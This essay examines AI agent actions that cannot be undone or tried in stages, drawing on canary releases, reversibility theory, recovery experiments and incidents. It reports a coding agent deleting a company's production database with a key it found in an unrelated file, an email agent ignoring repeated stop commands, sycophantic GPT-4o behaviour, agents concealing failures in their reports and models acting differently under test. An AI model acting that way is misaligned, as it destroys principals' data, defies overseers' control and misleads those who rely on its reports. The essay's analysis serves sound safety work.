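# AI actions that cannot be undone or tried on a small scale

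## How staged trials work and which AI actions escape them

Staged exposure, or a staged trial, means applying an action to a small part of its target first and widening it only if the results are good. Software companies send a new version to a few per cent of their users before the rest get it, and AI companies do much the same with new models. The method suits systems that nobody fully understands, because people can watch what the system does and withdraw it if it performs badly.

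Some actions cannot be tested in such a trial. A developer who publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies, and a bank cannot reverse a payment that the payment system treats as final. People have always had to take actions like these, but as they hand more of their work to AI systems, the systems take some of these actions for them. People who monitor the results then discover a mistake only when it is too late to correct it.

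### An agent, a tool call and a principal

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who returns from a business trip and asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to submit the receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs an answer from a person. Its tools here are the shared drive and the expense software, without which it could not file the claim.

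Each request that an agent makes to a tool is a tool call. Opening the expense policy is a tool call that changes nothing, while submitting the hotel bill is one that creates an entry in the company's books and may trigger a payment. A single task can contain both kinds of call, so it makes sense to look at them one by one, even though most of what agents do has modest effects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of actions appear irreversible.

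The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, in this case the employee. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling agents' actions by how far people can undo them, judged by the principal's means of recovery. Suppose the agent files the hotel bill twice. If the employee can withdraw the duplicate, the mistake is small. If only the accounts department can delete a claim, the employee depends on somebody else's help, which Waghmare and Sufi do not count as the employee's own power to restore things. The employer may well have allowed the agent to submit claims, but a permitted action can still go wrong in a way that nobody can reverse.

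### Why people judge an agent by what happens

A person can check an agent's action before it runs or afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, call these "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation, and argue that checking afterwards is often much easier, mainly because code is hard to understand by reading it, while the result of running it is often easy to assess. In the expense claim, for example, the employee can check the submitted amount at a glance without knowing how the model read a smudged figure on a taxi receipt.

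A person reviewing a present-day agent has to follow much more than code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software components. All this arrives faster than a person can read it carefully. It can be impossible in practice to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent picked one tool over another. The reviewer can't simply trust the agent's own account, because the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action and the agent may conceal a failure in its closing report. People who must approve one step after another also stop paying close attention to what they approve.

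So a reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning has grounds for looking at the consequences. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewing outputs alone also misses errors, and they want people to supervise agents while they work. Patil and colleagues say that anyone who lets an action run before checking it needs either a way to undo it or a limit on the damage it can do. Their example of a tolerable risk is a pizza that goes to the wrong address. A user who accepts that risk might not want the agent to deal with the bank at all.

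The condition is there because a person who judges by consequences has to let some bad consequences happen. A staged trial keeps them small.

### A staged trial from start to finish

Software engineers call the usual form of staged trial "canarying", after the canaries that miners took underground as an early warning of dangerous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, explains why software that has already been tested still needs a staged trial. Test environments are never identical to the real service, and tests do not cover every situation, so some defects will get through. Releasing a new version everywhere at once would spread those defects across the whole service.

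The chapter works through an example. Engineers have a new version of a web service and, without knowing it, have introduced a fault that makes 20% of requests fail. They direct 5% of the traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the other 95% on the old one (the control). The share of all requests that fail because of the fault is the exposed share multiplied by the failure rate:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

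If the engineers had released the new version to everyone, 20% of requests would have failed. They would have learned about the same fault either way, but on a service that handles a million requests an hour, with an hour needed to notice and reverse the fault, the full release would have caused 200,000 failed requests instead of 10,000.

The engineers then compare the error rates of the two versions directly, because a rise of one percentage point in the overall rate is easy to overlook. The comparison makes the fault obvious, since the new version produces nearly all the errors. If the two rates are similar, the engineers widen the release and keep watching as more traffic reaches the new version. If the rates are far apart, they stop the release and carry out a rollback, returning the service to the earlier version that worked. Google contrasts this with a team that has no rollback, whose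 engineers must find the defect, repair it and release the repair while users keep running into errors.

A staged trial has to run long enough, and on varied enough requests, to resemble the full release. A trial run at night, when there are few requests, will probably not reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. The engineers also have to measure something that corresponds to a real problem for users. If they choose the wrong measure, the trial can go wrong without anybody noticing.

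According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first tried an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. Their ratings and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and went ahead. It started the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By 27 April it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

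The small trial failed because the ratings measured whether people enjoyed the answers, and people tend to enjoy agreement. Rolling back to the old model limited the damage, but it could not undo any decision someone had already made on the new model's advice.

### What a staged trial needs

Google lists three requirements for a canary release of software: a way to apply the change to a subset, a way to evaluate whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses the evaluation. Likewise, to try any action in stages, people need a part of the target that they can expose on its own, results that arrive before the next step, and a way to stop or repair what they have begun.

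In a staged trial, the effects must stay within the part being tested. They usually do when that part is five per cent of web traffic, but Google warns that a faulty canary can also disturb the control group if the two share infrastructure. The part must also be similar enough to the whole for the results to apply to both.

Staged trials are harder to time for agents than for ordinary web services. A failed web request shows up at once, but Patil and colleagues point out that feedback on an agent's action may come late, after further work has been built on the mistake. If an agent enters a wrong supplier address in January, the mistake may go unnoticed until invoices fail to arrive in March. An operator who expanded the trial from 5% to 100% of suppliers in February would have had no sign of the problem.

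Stopping or reversing a command does not always undo its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing recovery by its consequences and not by the command that was run. Restoring a file on one's own computer does not retract a release that has gone out, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has copied. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) make a related distinction between an agent's working memory, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, where they can reverse only some changes. A more capable model does not remove this limit. As they put it, better planning cannot unsend an email that has already reached its reader.

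### Four actions compared

A software update can meet all three needs. For example, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, described in May 2026 how it updates the system that runs its customers' programs. Changes go out in waves, first to customers on the free plan and more slowly to the most critical groups. The system monitors each wave automatically, and if a change breaks something, it rolls the change back after a small percentage of the free customers have been affected. This process started more than 50 times in one seven-day period.

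Cloudflare did not always take the same care with configuration changes, which alter settings such as security rules rather than the programs themselves. InfoQ (2026) reported that an internal system used to spread these changes across the whole network within seconds, and that faulty settings led to widespread failures. According to Cloudflare, global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025 prompted its reforms. It has since built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically. Security rules had reached every data centre at once only because Cloudflare's delivery system worked that way, and the company was able to change it.

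With other actions the obstacle lies in the action, or in rules that the principal has no power to change.

One action that escapes staged trials is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights. A single download contains the whole model, and the developer can neither confine the copies nor retrieve them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that such models spread irreversibly on the web and that people can modify them as they like. The developer could first offer the model to a few customers through its own servers and would learn something from that, but not what strangers would do with a copy they can alter freely.

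A large final payment can't be tested in stages because the sender can no longer stop it once it takes effect, before anyone can tell from its consequences whether it was right. Fedwire, the US central bank's transfer system, carries payments that are generally large and time-critical, according to the Richmond Fed. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* describes a payment as final and irrevocable once the money is in the receiving institution's account or the payment order has been sent to that institution, whichever happens first. A trial payment of one dollar could confirm that the account exists, but not that the sender was right to pay ten million dollars into it.

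A message sent to a million people at once escapes a staged trial because the whole audience has it before the first reaction comes back, and the sender cannot make anyone forget it. Many firms could send a routine newsletter to a thousand subscribers first. But if the message contains real news, those first readers can pass it on to everyone else.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists starting financial transactions and sending communications among its examples of irreversible agent actions, and an agent that handles a company's correspondence or invoices may do both every day. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* recommends phased rollout where nobody yet knows how a system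 fails. For high-stakes or irreversible actions, it instead recommends approval gates, which are technical stops that hold an action until an authorised person or system allows it. These gates move the review to before the action, when Patil and colleagues found an agent's work hardest to judge.

An approval gate helps only if people know which actions need approval, and a tool call that messages a million people may look much like one that messages a single colleague. How can people recognise an action that needs approval before the agent carries it out, and what oversight is left if they cannot wait for the results?

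## What it means for an action to be irreversible

An AI agent's action is irreversible if the principal can neither restore what it changed nor adequately compensate for its effects. People need to know which actions are irreversible because those need to be checked beforehand.

In a literal sense, every action is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs in one direction, so a person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get those hours back. But Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, note that people could in principle undo any change, given enough time, energy and resources, which would mean that no change is irreversible. They therefore ask whether a particular party can undo it. For example, a new law may be irreversible for a citizen who has to live under it, although the government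 could repeal it.

Researchers often use the word "irreversible" without saying which sense they mean. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 scientific articles that relied on the concept, about three quarters of which didn't define it. Some researchers called a change irreversible if nobody could reverse it on a timescale that matters to people. Others used the word only for changes that nobody could ever reverse, such as an extinction. The same ambiguity arises with AI agents. An agent might delete a file that its owner can't restore but the hosting company can, or it might reveal a secret to a stranger, which nobody can undo.

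### Restoration, compensation and containment

Restoration returns the affected state to what it was before the action. If an agent moves a document to the wrong folder, the employee can move it back. Compensation is a further action that makes up for the first at a limited cost, without restoring the old state. If the agent orders the wrong printer, the employee can send it back, pay £15 for postage and order the right one. Containment stops an action from having further effects but leaves the existing ones in place. If the agent sets up a monthly payment by mistake, the employee can cancel it, but the recipient keeps the two instalments already paid.

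Containment limits the damage, and that is often worth a great deal, but an action that people can only contain is still irreversible.

Whether compensation is adequate is a matter of judgement. Pols and Romijn borrow the example of a loaf of bread, which may compensate someone for a lost glass of water but is no substitute for it. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and measures it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether something else could replace what people lost. Whether it can be replaced depends on why they valued it. A second printer of the same model completely replaces the first because nobody cares which one does the printing, but a new photograph doesn't replace the only picture of somebody's grandmother. Sunstein similarly argues that people may well accept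 money for losing goods that are "qualitatively distinctive" but not infinitely valuable, even though they don't get the same kind of thing back.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. The definition used for agents is both descriptive and evaluative, since someone has to decide what counts as adequate. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, writes that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a remedy was enough.

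Whether an action is reversible does not determine how bad it is. An email with a misspelt name is irreversible once the recipient has read it, but nobody minds. An agent that deletes a hospital's appointment records has made a grave mistake, even if technicians can restore every record from a backup within the hour. Someone who considered only reversibility would worry about the email and allow the deletion. Waghmare and Sufi keep severity separate from reversibility for this reason, and they note that an action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

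### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the principal must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside the principal's control can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose a shop's agent edits the price list on the shop's website and enters £10 for a coat that costs £100. The shop can restore the old price if the website keeps earlier versions of the page, or if the agent saved a copy before editing. A log that records only that the agent changed a price at two o'clock is not enough, because it doesn't contain the old price. The owner may remember the price of one coat, but not the prices of 4,000 items.

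A complete record is of little use to an owner who cannot access it. If the web designer holds the only copy, the owner depends on the designer, just as the employee with the duplicate expense claim depended on the accounts department.

Now suppose the owner does have a copy and puts the old price back straight away, but a customer has already ordered the coat for £10. The shop must still either honour the order at a loss or cancel it. If the agent had made the same mistake in an unpublished draft, nobody could have ordered anything. This last condition is the hardest to check, since the owner may have no way of knowing who looked at the page.

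### What the recovery experiments found

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file and the researchers tried to remove the edit by three methods. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a merge, compared the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one to remove only the agent's change. They ran each method in four situations on four versions of the text, for 48 observations. The results were the same for every version of the text.

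| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Old text returns | Old text returns | Old text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | Nothing changes, colleague's work survives | Agent's edit goes, colleague's work survives |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | Nothing changes, colleague's work survives | Nothing changes, colleague's work survives |

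In the fourth situation no saved copy was available, and the test system withheld the agent's edit in all 12 observations.

The main result, in the first column of outcomes, is that putting back the saved copy destroyed a colleague's legitimate work in all eight cases with a later edit. The restored file was identical to the old copy, so a person who compared the two would have concluded that the recovery had succeeded. A recovery therefore has to remove the mistake and keep whatever people have properly done since. When the mistake and the later edit affected the same line, no method could do both, and the two careful methods left the decision to a person.

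The second experiment covered Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi tried six tools in 16 situations with two texts each, then repeated all 32 observations and got the same results. In Git, they let an agent save a version and undid it with a command that steps back one version. This worked in the ordinary case, but when a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk. When the agent had saved its version halfway through combining two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that the combination was under way.

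The database experiment produced the same kind of loss. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers deleted the table. The database then looked as it had at the start, but the new row was gone. In another variant, the deletion left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses to number rows, so the database had not fully returned to its old state, though few users would notice. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* compares this kind of incomplete reversal to spilled flour. Most of the flour is easy to clean up, but the last particle is almost impossible to find, so the chance of a complete reversal is a poor measure of how reversible something is.

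SQLite also had a plain undo command, but it did nothing because the agent's change had become permanent before the tool reported back. Recovery worked when the researchers had saved the old value and wrote it back only if nobody had changed that row since.

In their third experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unfinished text and tried to recover it. They tested 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, twice each. When they opened the page afresh, the full draft came back only if the page had been saving every keystroke on the computer. When they used the browser's command for reopening a closed tab, text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in an editor with formatting did not come back in any of the three. They controlled the browsers in different ways, so Safari itself may not have caused the difference.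 Still, closing a tab was harmless on one page and lost the whole draft on another.

These were all small, artificial cases that the researchers chose to test particular claims about recovery. They don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use, and none involved two people writing at the same time. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an undo command makes an action safe, and the experiments produced several.

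### The deletion at PocketOS

A much larger recovery took place in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to work on a test version of its software. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the company's data. Using an access key it found in an unrelated file, the agent took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

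On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Crane treated three months of bookings as gone, restored an old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. But OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry of the same date, reports "significant data loss".

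Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms much of Crane's. Customers who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately and had no undo option. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copy was used for the recovery. Railway had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but Crane had publicly attacked Railway two days earlier and had no reason to invent a recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

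### Irreversible for whom, and when

PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, though Railway could. The deletion fails Waghmare and Sufi's second condition for reversibility, because PocketOS could recover its data only if Railway happened to have a copy and agreed to look for it. It also fails the third, because the rental firms had spent a Saturday acting on the missing records.

After the PocketOS rescue, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost a database that Railway could not restore. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer reports wiping a business's bookings, customer details and financial records with a command inside the database, and asks for the same rescue that PocketOS got. A reply on Railway's support forum explains that this is impossible. Railway guards against the loss of a whole volume, but here the volume was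 intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction. The customer had no backups, so Railway had nothing to roll back to. The customer had copied the remaining data files and was trying to piece the records together from them. The two losses must have looked much alike to the businesses, and the only important difference was how the data was deleted.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on when someone tries. Someone who deletes a volume on Railway's website can reverse the deletion on Saturday but not on Tuesday. Recovery also becomes harder as people build on the new state, as the file experiment showed. By the time Railway found the old PocketOS data, the company was running on a restored backup with reconstructed bookings. If its staff had put Friday's database back, they would have erased whatever customers had entered since. A deadline can also rule out a remedy. Tom's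 Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. If the raw footage survives, the editors can cut the season again, but they are unlikely to finish before the planned release.

Whether an action can be undone is a slightly different question from whether anyone knows it can. PocketOS's data was recoverable all weekend because the copy that saved the company existed, whether or not Crane knew of it. But Crane could not plan on a copy that nobody had confirmed, and the rental firms still had to do their emergency work. There is even more uncertainty before an action, when the person deciding has only a belief about which backups exist and whether they work. A backup that nobody has tried to restore is weak evidence that an action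 is reversible.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on whose loss counts. Pols and Romijn call a change irreversible for a party if three conditions hold. The party can expect the effects to last for at least its lifetime. It cannot undo them or acquire the means to do so. The change destroys something for which the party has reason to think there is no substitute, or creates something that the party has reason to think has no functional equivalent. Their example is a 99-year lease that the government of Tanzania grants to a foreign investor. The country will get the land back, but the farmers who used it will have died by then. A lifetime is far too long a measure for most of what an agent does, since a company can fail in a week. Their choice of party matters more, because they look at the people whom a change affects, while Waghmare and Sufi look at the principal's means of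 recovery. A bank whose agent closes the wrong account can reopen it in a minute, but by then the account's owner may have lost the house that the money was meant to buy. The condition about outsiders catches some of these cases if whoever applies it counts the bank's customer as an outsider.

### Four hard cases

Deleting a post that people have already read is containment, because it only stops new readers from seeing it. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. If the poster could show that nobody had opened or copied the post, deletion would amount to restoration. The poster usually can't show this, even for a post that was up for only three seconds, and has to assume that somebody did.

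If an agent revokes a working password by mistake, the administrator can issue a new one. Nobody valued the old string of characters for itself, so by Verbruggen's standard of function the loss is made good as soon as the new password works. The case is different when the owner revokes a password because a stranger has obtained it. Railway had to deal with this in October 2026, in an attack unconnected with PocketOS. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that an intruder obtained and decrypted customers' stored settings in up to 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000 of them, before the company expelled the intruder. The stolen data included keys for paid AI services, and TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the unauthorised use at roughly $740,000. Revoking a key prevents further charges, but somebody still has to refund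 or pay the existing ones, and the thief has already seen any private data read with the key.

An agent books a £400 flight for the wrong week, and the airline refunds £370. The refund compensates for the mistake at a cost of £30, and most people would call the action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi warn, however, that a refund does not prove that all the consequences are bounded. If the £400 was the traveller's rent money and the refund takes three weeks, the traveller may face a late fee or a dispute with the landlord, and the airline won't pay for either.

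Suppose an agent sends a client's confidential plans to a competitor, and the client stops trusting the firm. The firm cannot restore that trust exactly as it was, because there is no saved copy to write back and the client knows what happened. The firm can apologise, pay damages and behave well for years, and clients do sometimes come back. But only the client can decide whether that is enough. The firm cannot know what the client will decide when it lets the agent send the file, so it has no grounds at that point for treating the action as reversible.

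## Why some actions cannot be tried on a small scale

If a firm's AI agent is about to send a client's plans to a competitor, the firm can't try the disclosure on a small scale, because even one page may give the plans away. The firm also can't undo the disclosure afterwards. Actions that can't be tried on a small scale often can't be undone either, but an action can have one of these properties without the other.

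### Four combinations

The table gives an example of each combination, taking the firm's systems as they are today.

| | The firm can undo it | The firm cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can stage it | Releasing a new version of a web service to 5% of users first | Deleting old customer records in batches, with no backup |
| The firm cannot stage it | Switching the whole stock database to read-only | Telling a competitor a trade secret |

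Suppose an agent has marked 100,000 customer records as out of date. It permanently deletes 1,000 of them, then waits while staff check the deleted names against recent orders. If 2% of the marked records belong to active customers, this trial limits the loss to about 20 needed records instead of 2,000.

A larger first batch is more likely to expose a fault, but it also destroys more records. If the agent is wrong about a share p of the records, a random batch of n contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one mistake per 1,000 records, that probability is about 10% for a batch of 100 and 63% for a batch of 1,000.

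The read-only switch, by contrast, immediately stops all employees from saving changes, but an administrator can turn it off a minute later. Like the disclosure of the trade secret, it is a one-shot action, meaning that it takes full effect at once. The administrator therefore cannot use early results to correct it along the way and can only reverse it entirely afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi label actions only by whether people can undo them. Their most severe label covers both unrecoverable destruction and disclosure, so deleting the records and disclosing the trade secret would get the same label, even though working in batches helps only with the deletion.

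Whether people can carry out an action in stages also depends on the tool. The agent at PocketOS deleted the whole database with a single request. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), by the accountancy body ICAEW, says that the founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it. If the agent had deleted bookings a hundred at a time and paused after each batch, he could have stepped in.

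Five obstacles can stand in the way of a staged trial.

### An action with no smaller version

Some actions can't be tried on a small scale because they can't be done in part. A country can't change from driving on the left to driving on the right by starting with a tenth of its cars. Similarly, an agent can't test a ten-year lease for a shop by signing only part of it.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle, in *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit* (1970), called a long series of dice throws a "divisible experiment" and a single throw a non-divisible one. Probabilities give people knowledge about the series, but he thought they were no better than a racing tipster's choice of horse for predicting the single throw. His business example is a firm that puts much of its money into a new kind of plant, which it can build only once in twenty years. The firm has no series of similar cases to average, and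 one failure may ruin it. He called such a decision a "crucial experiment" because carrying it out destroys the conditions in which the firm made it. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* gives the example of Shell's decision to cut its capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. Shell could not run a series of trials because refineries are hard to shut down and restart.

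Derbyshire also reports a standard reply to Shackle: people can assign subjective probabilities to an event that happens only once. Doing so may help them decide, but a subjective probability is a judgement made before the act and does not supply the evidence that a trial would have produced.

Shackle's discussion of insurance shows that an action can be divisible for one party but not for another. A disaster is a single event for the person it strikes, while the insurer pools it with tens of thousands of similar risks. Likewise, a company that supplies leasing agents to 5,000 shops could let 50 shops sign first and learn from the results. But each of those 50 shops would still have made a ten-year commitment it couldn't try out first, and the supplier, unlike an insurer, may owe it nothing if the commitment goes badly. To find out whether an action is divisible, people should ask whether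 the particular principal could carry out one part, leave the rest undone and learn something about the rest.

### A first copy that spreads by itself

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that raises this share by copying itself from one chromosome to the matching chromosome. This lets it spread through a wild population even if it makes its carriers slightly less fit.

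Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled what happens after a small release. In the simplest version, a drive spreads if

f(1 + P) > 1,

where f is the fitness of the carriers relative to wild animals and P is the probability that the copying succeeds. If carriers are 10% less fit and the copying works half the time, the result is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the drive spreads. In experiments, P has typically ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. When the researchers simulated a population of 500 animals, releasing ten carriers nearly guaranteed that the drive took hold. With five linked populations, one migrant every two generations was enough to make its escape to another population almost certain.

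The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had recommended field trials of gene drives. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* objects that a trial would probably amount to an uncontrollable release if the drives are this invasive. The evidence comes from models of drives that alter a population, not drives meant to shrink it. The models also omit local conditions that might contain a drive in a particular place, though nobody planning a trial could safely rely on those conditions.

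Researchers can study a gene drive in isolation. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* describes laboratories in temperate regions that work on tropical mosquitoes, which could not survive or find mates outside. These laboratories can learn whether the drive copies itself, but not how it would spread in the wild, because they are deliberately located away from any wild population.

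One way to tell whether an AI agent's action can be tried on a small scale is to ask whether further copies need the principal's consent. A software update reaches the next group of users only if the engineers send it, so they can start with a small group. But anyone who receives a leaked document can forward it. A developer can offer a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the first published copy is the full release because anyone who has it can share it.

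### A trial that gives the secret away

Sometimes a trial defeats the purpose of an action even if nobody passes on what they learn from it. An agent preparing a takeover bid could ask one large shareholder what price would be acceptable. The shareholder might tell no one but buy more shares before the bid.

Shackle saw the same problem with new techniques. Once a firm has shown that an invention works, its rivals can imitate it, and the firm can never restore their former ignorance or distrust. The firm would learn from a pilot plant whether the technique was worth using, but its rivals could learn this too.

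A small trial can undermine the full action if someone who takes part in the trial, or watches it, could use what they learn against that action. Customers who see a new checkout page usually can't do this, but fraudsters who happen to be in the test group for a new fraud filter can, because they find out which payments it blocks. A confidentiality agreement may solve the problem with a trusted shareholder, but it won't stop a fraudster.

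### Effects that appear only at full scale

Suppose a software company tests an AI purchasing agent with 50 shops. Each agent finds the cheapest supplier, and the goods arrive on time. The company then gives the agent to 10,000 shops, which all order from the same supplier on the same morning, and the supplier runs out of stock.

In 2010 some climate scientists made a similar argument about a geoengineering proposal to cool the planet by spraying sulphur into the stratosphere. Researchers can spray a little into clean air and study the droplets for a few hours. But continued spraying would make the existing particles grow, which would weaken the cooling, and nobody could keep the cloud in one place. The effects of a small amount would also be indistinguishable from ordinary variations in the weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and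 cooled the planet by about half a degree. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009, each releasing a tenth of that amount or less, had no measurable effect on the climate.

*Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) disputed the claim that geoengineering could only be tested by using it at full scale. The study ran a climate model in which sunlight weakened and strengthened in cycles of 2 to 64 years. Global temperature responded almost in proportion to the change in sunlight, so a weak test gave useful information about a strong one. A ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength of a doubling of carbon dioxide could show, with 90% confidence, that the true temperature response was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. That is a loose limit, and accurate estimates, particularly of regional rainfall, could take several decades. A short test would never reveal slow effects,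 such as changes in ocean circulation. The study also did not address how the reflective particles grow.

A weak effect and an absent one need different treatment. More observations help when the only difficulty is random variation. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a trial with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many, which is demanding but possible. But if a supplier has 5,000 items in stock, 50 orders will not cause a shortage however often a company repeats the trial. People can tell the two cases apart by asking whether a longer or repeated trial would eventually reveal the feared effect.

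### A deadline that comes before the results

An AI agent is bidding for a warehouse in an auction that closes at noon. The buyer won't find out until next winter whether the roof leaks. Shackle (1986) observed in *Decision* that people keep imagining possible outcomes until the deadline for deciding, and the buyer can do little else before noon.

A trial can't inform a decision if its effects would take longer to appear and be assessed than the time left to decide. Who set the deadline matters, because a principal who chose the date can move it. Time may also be short because people started late. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that if governments wanted geoengineering available by 2050, they would have to begin tests decades earlier or decide without enough information.

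### Weeks of success on a toy inbox

Other actions allow a small trial, but the trial gives a misleading result. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort mail in what she called her toy inbox. The agent suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this had worked for weeks and made her overconfident.

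In February 2026 she gave the agent the same instruction for her real inbox. According to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, this inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This removed the instruction to wait for approval, and the agent began clearing out her mail. In a screenshot that Willison describes, she asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing. By 6:03 she has told it to stop three times, but it carries on. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent to shut it down.

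Yue was not sure compaction was the whole explanation. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one. The extent of the damage is also unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed and archived hundreds. Archived mail remains in the account, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover many of the emails.

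Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, raised the incident at a technology conference and asked how to make sure such systems are rigorously tested. If Yue's explanation is right, the toy inbox was too small to set off the fault, so more weeks of testing on it would not have helped. A hundred runs without a failure would justify 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3%, but only for inboxes like that one. Yue tested on a separate inbox and never exposed part of the real one first.

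She could have started with a hundred real messages, then a thousand, checking the results after each step. She would also have needed a way to stop the agent from outside the conversation, since compaction could remove an instruction given within it. Small batches alone would not have been enough. One of the agent's commands in the screenshot searched for at most 20 messages, but another included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone, and nobody had a chance to look at the results between batches.

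A trial can also make an action look worse than it is. In simulations by MacMynowski and colleagues, rainfall over the Indian subcontinent changed about six times as much per degree of global temperature change in a two-year cycle as in a 64-year one, partly because land responds faster than the ocean. Someone who judged geoengineering by a short test would overestimate the effect of sustained use on the monsoon. Trials of AI systems can also mislead because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

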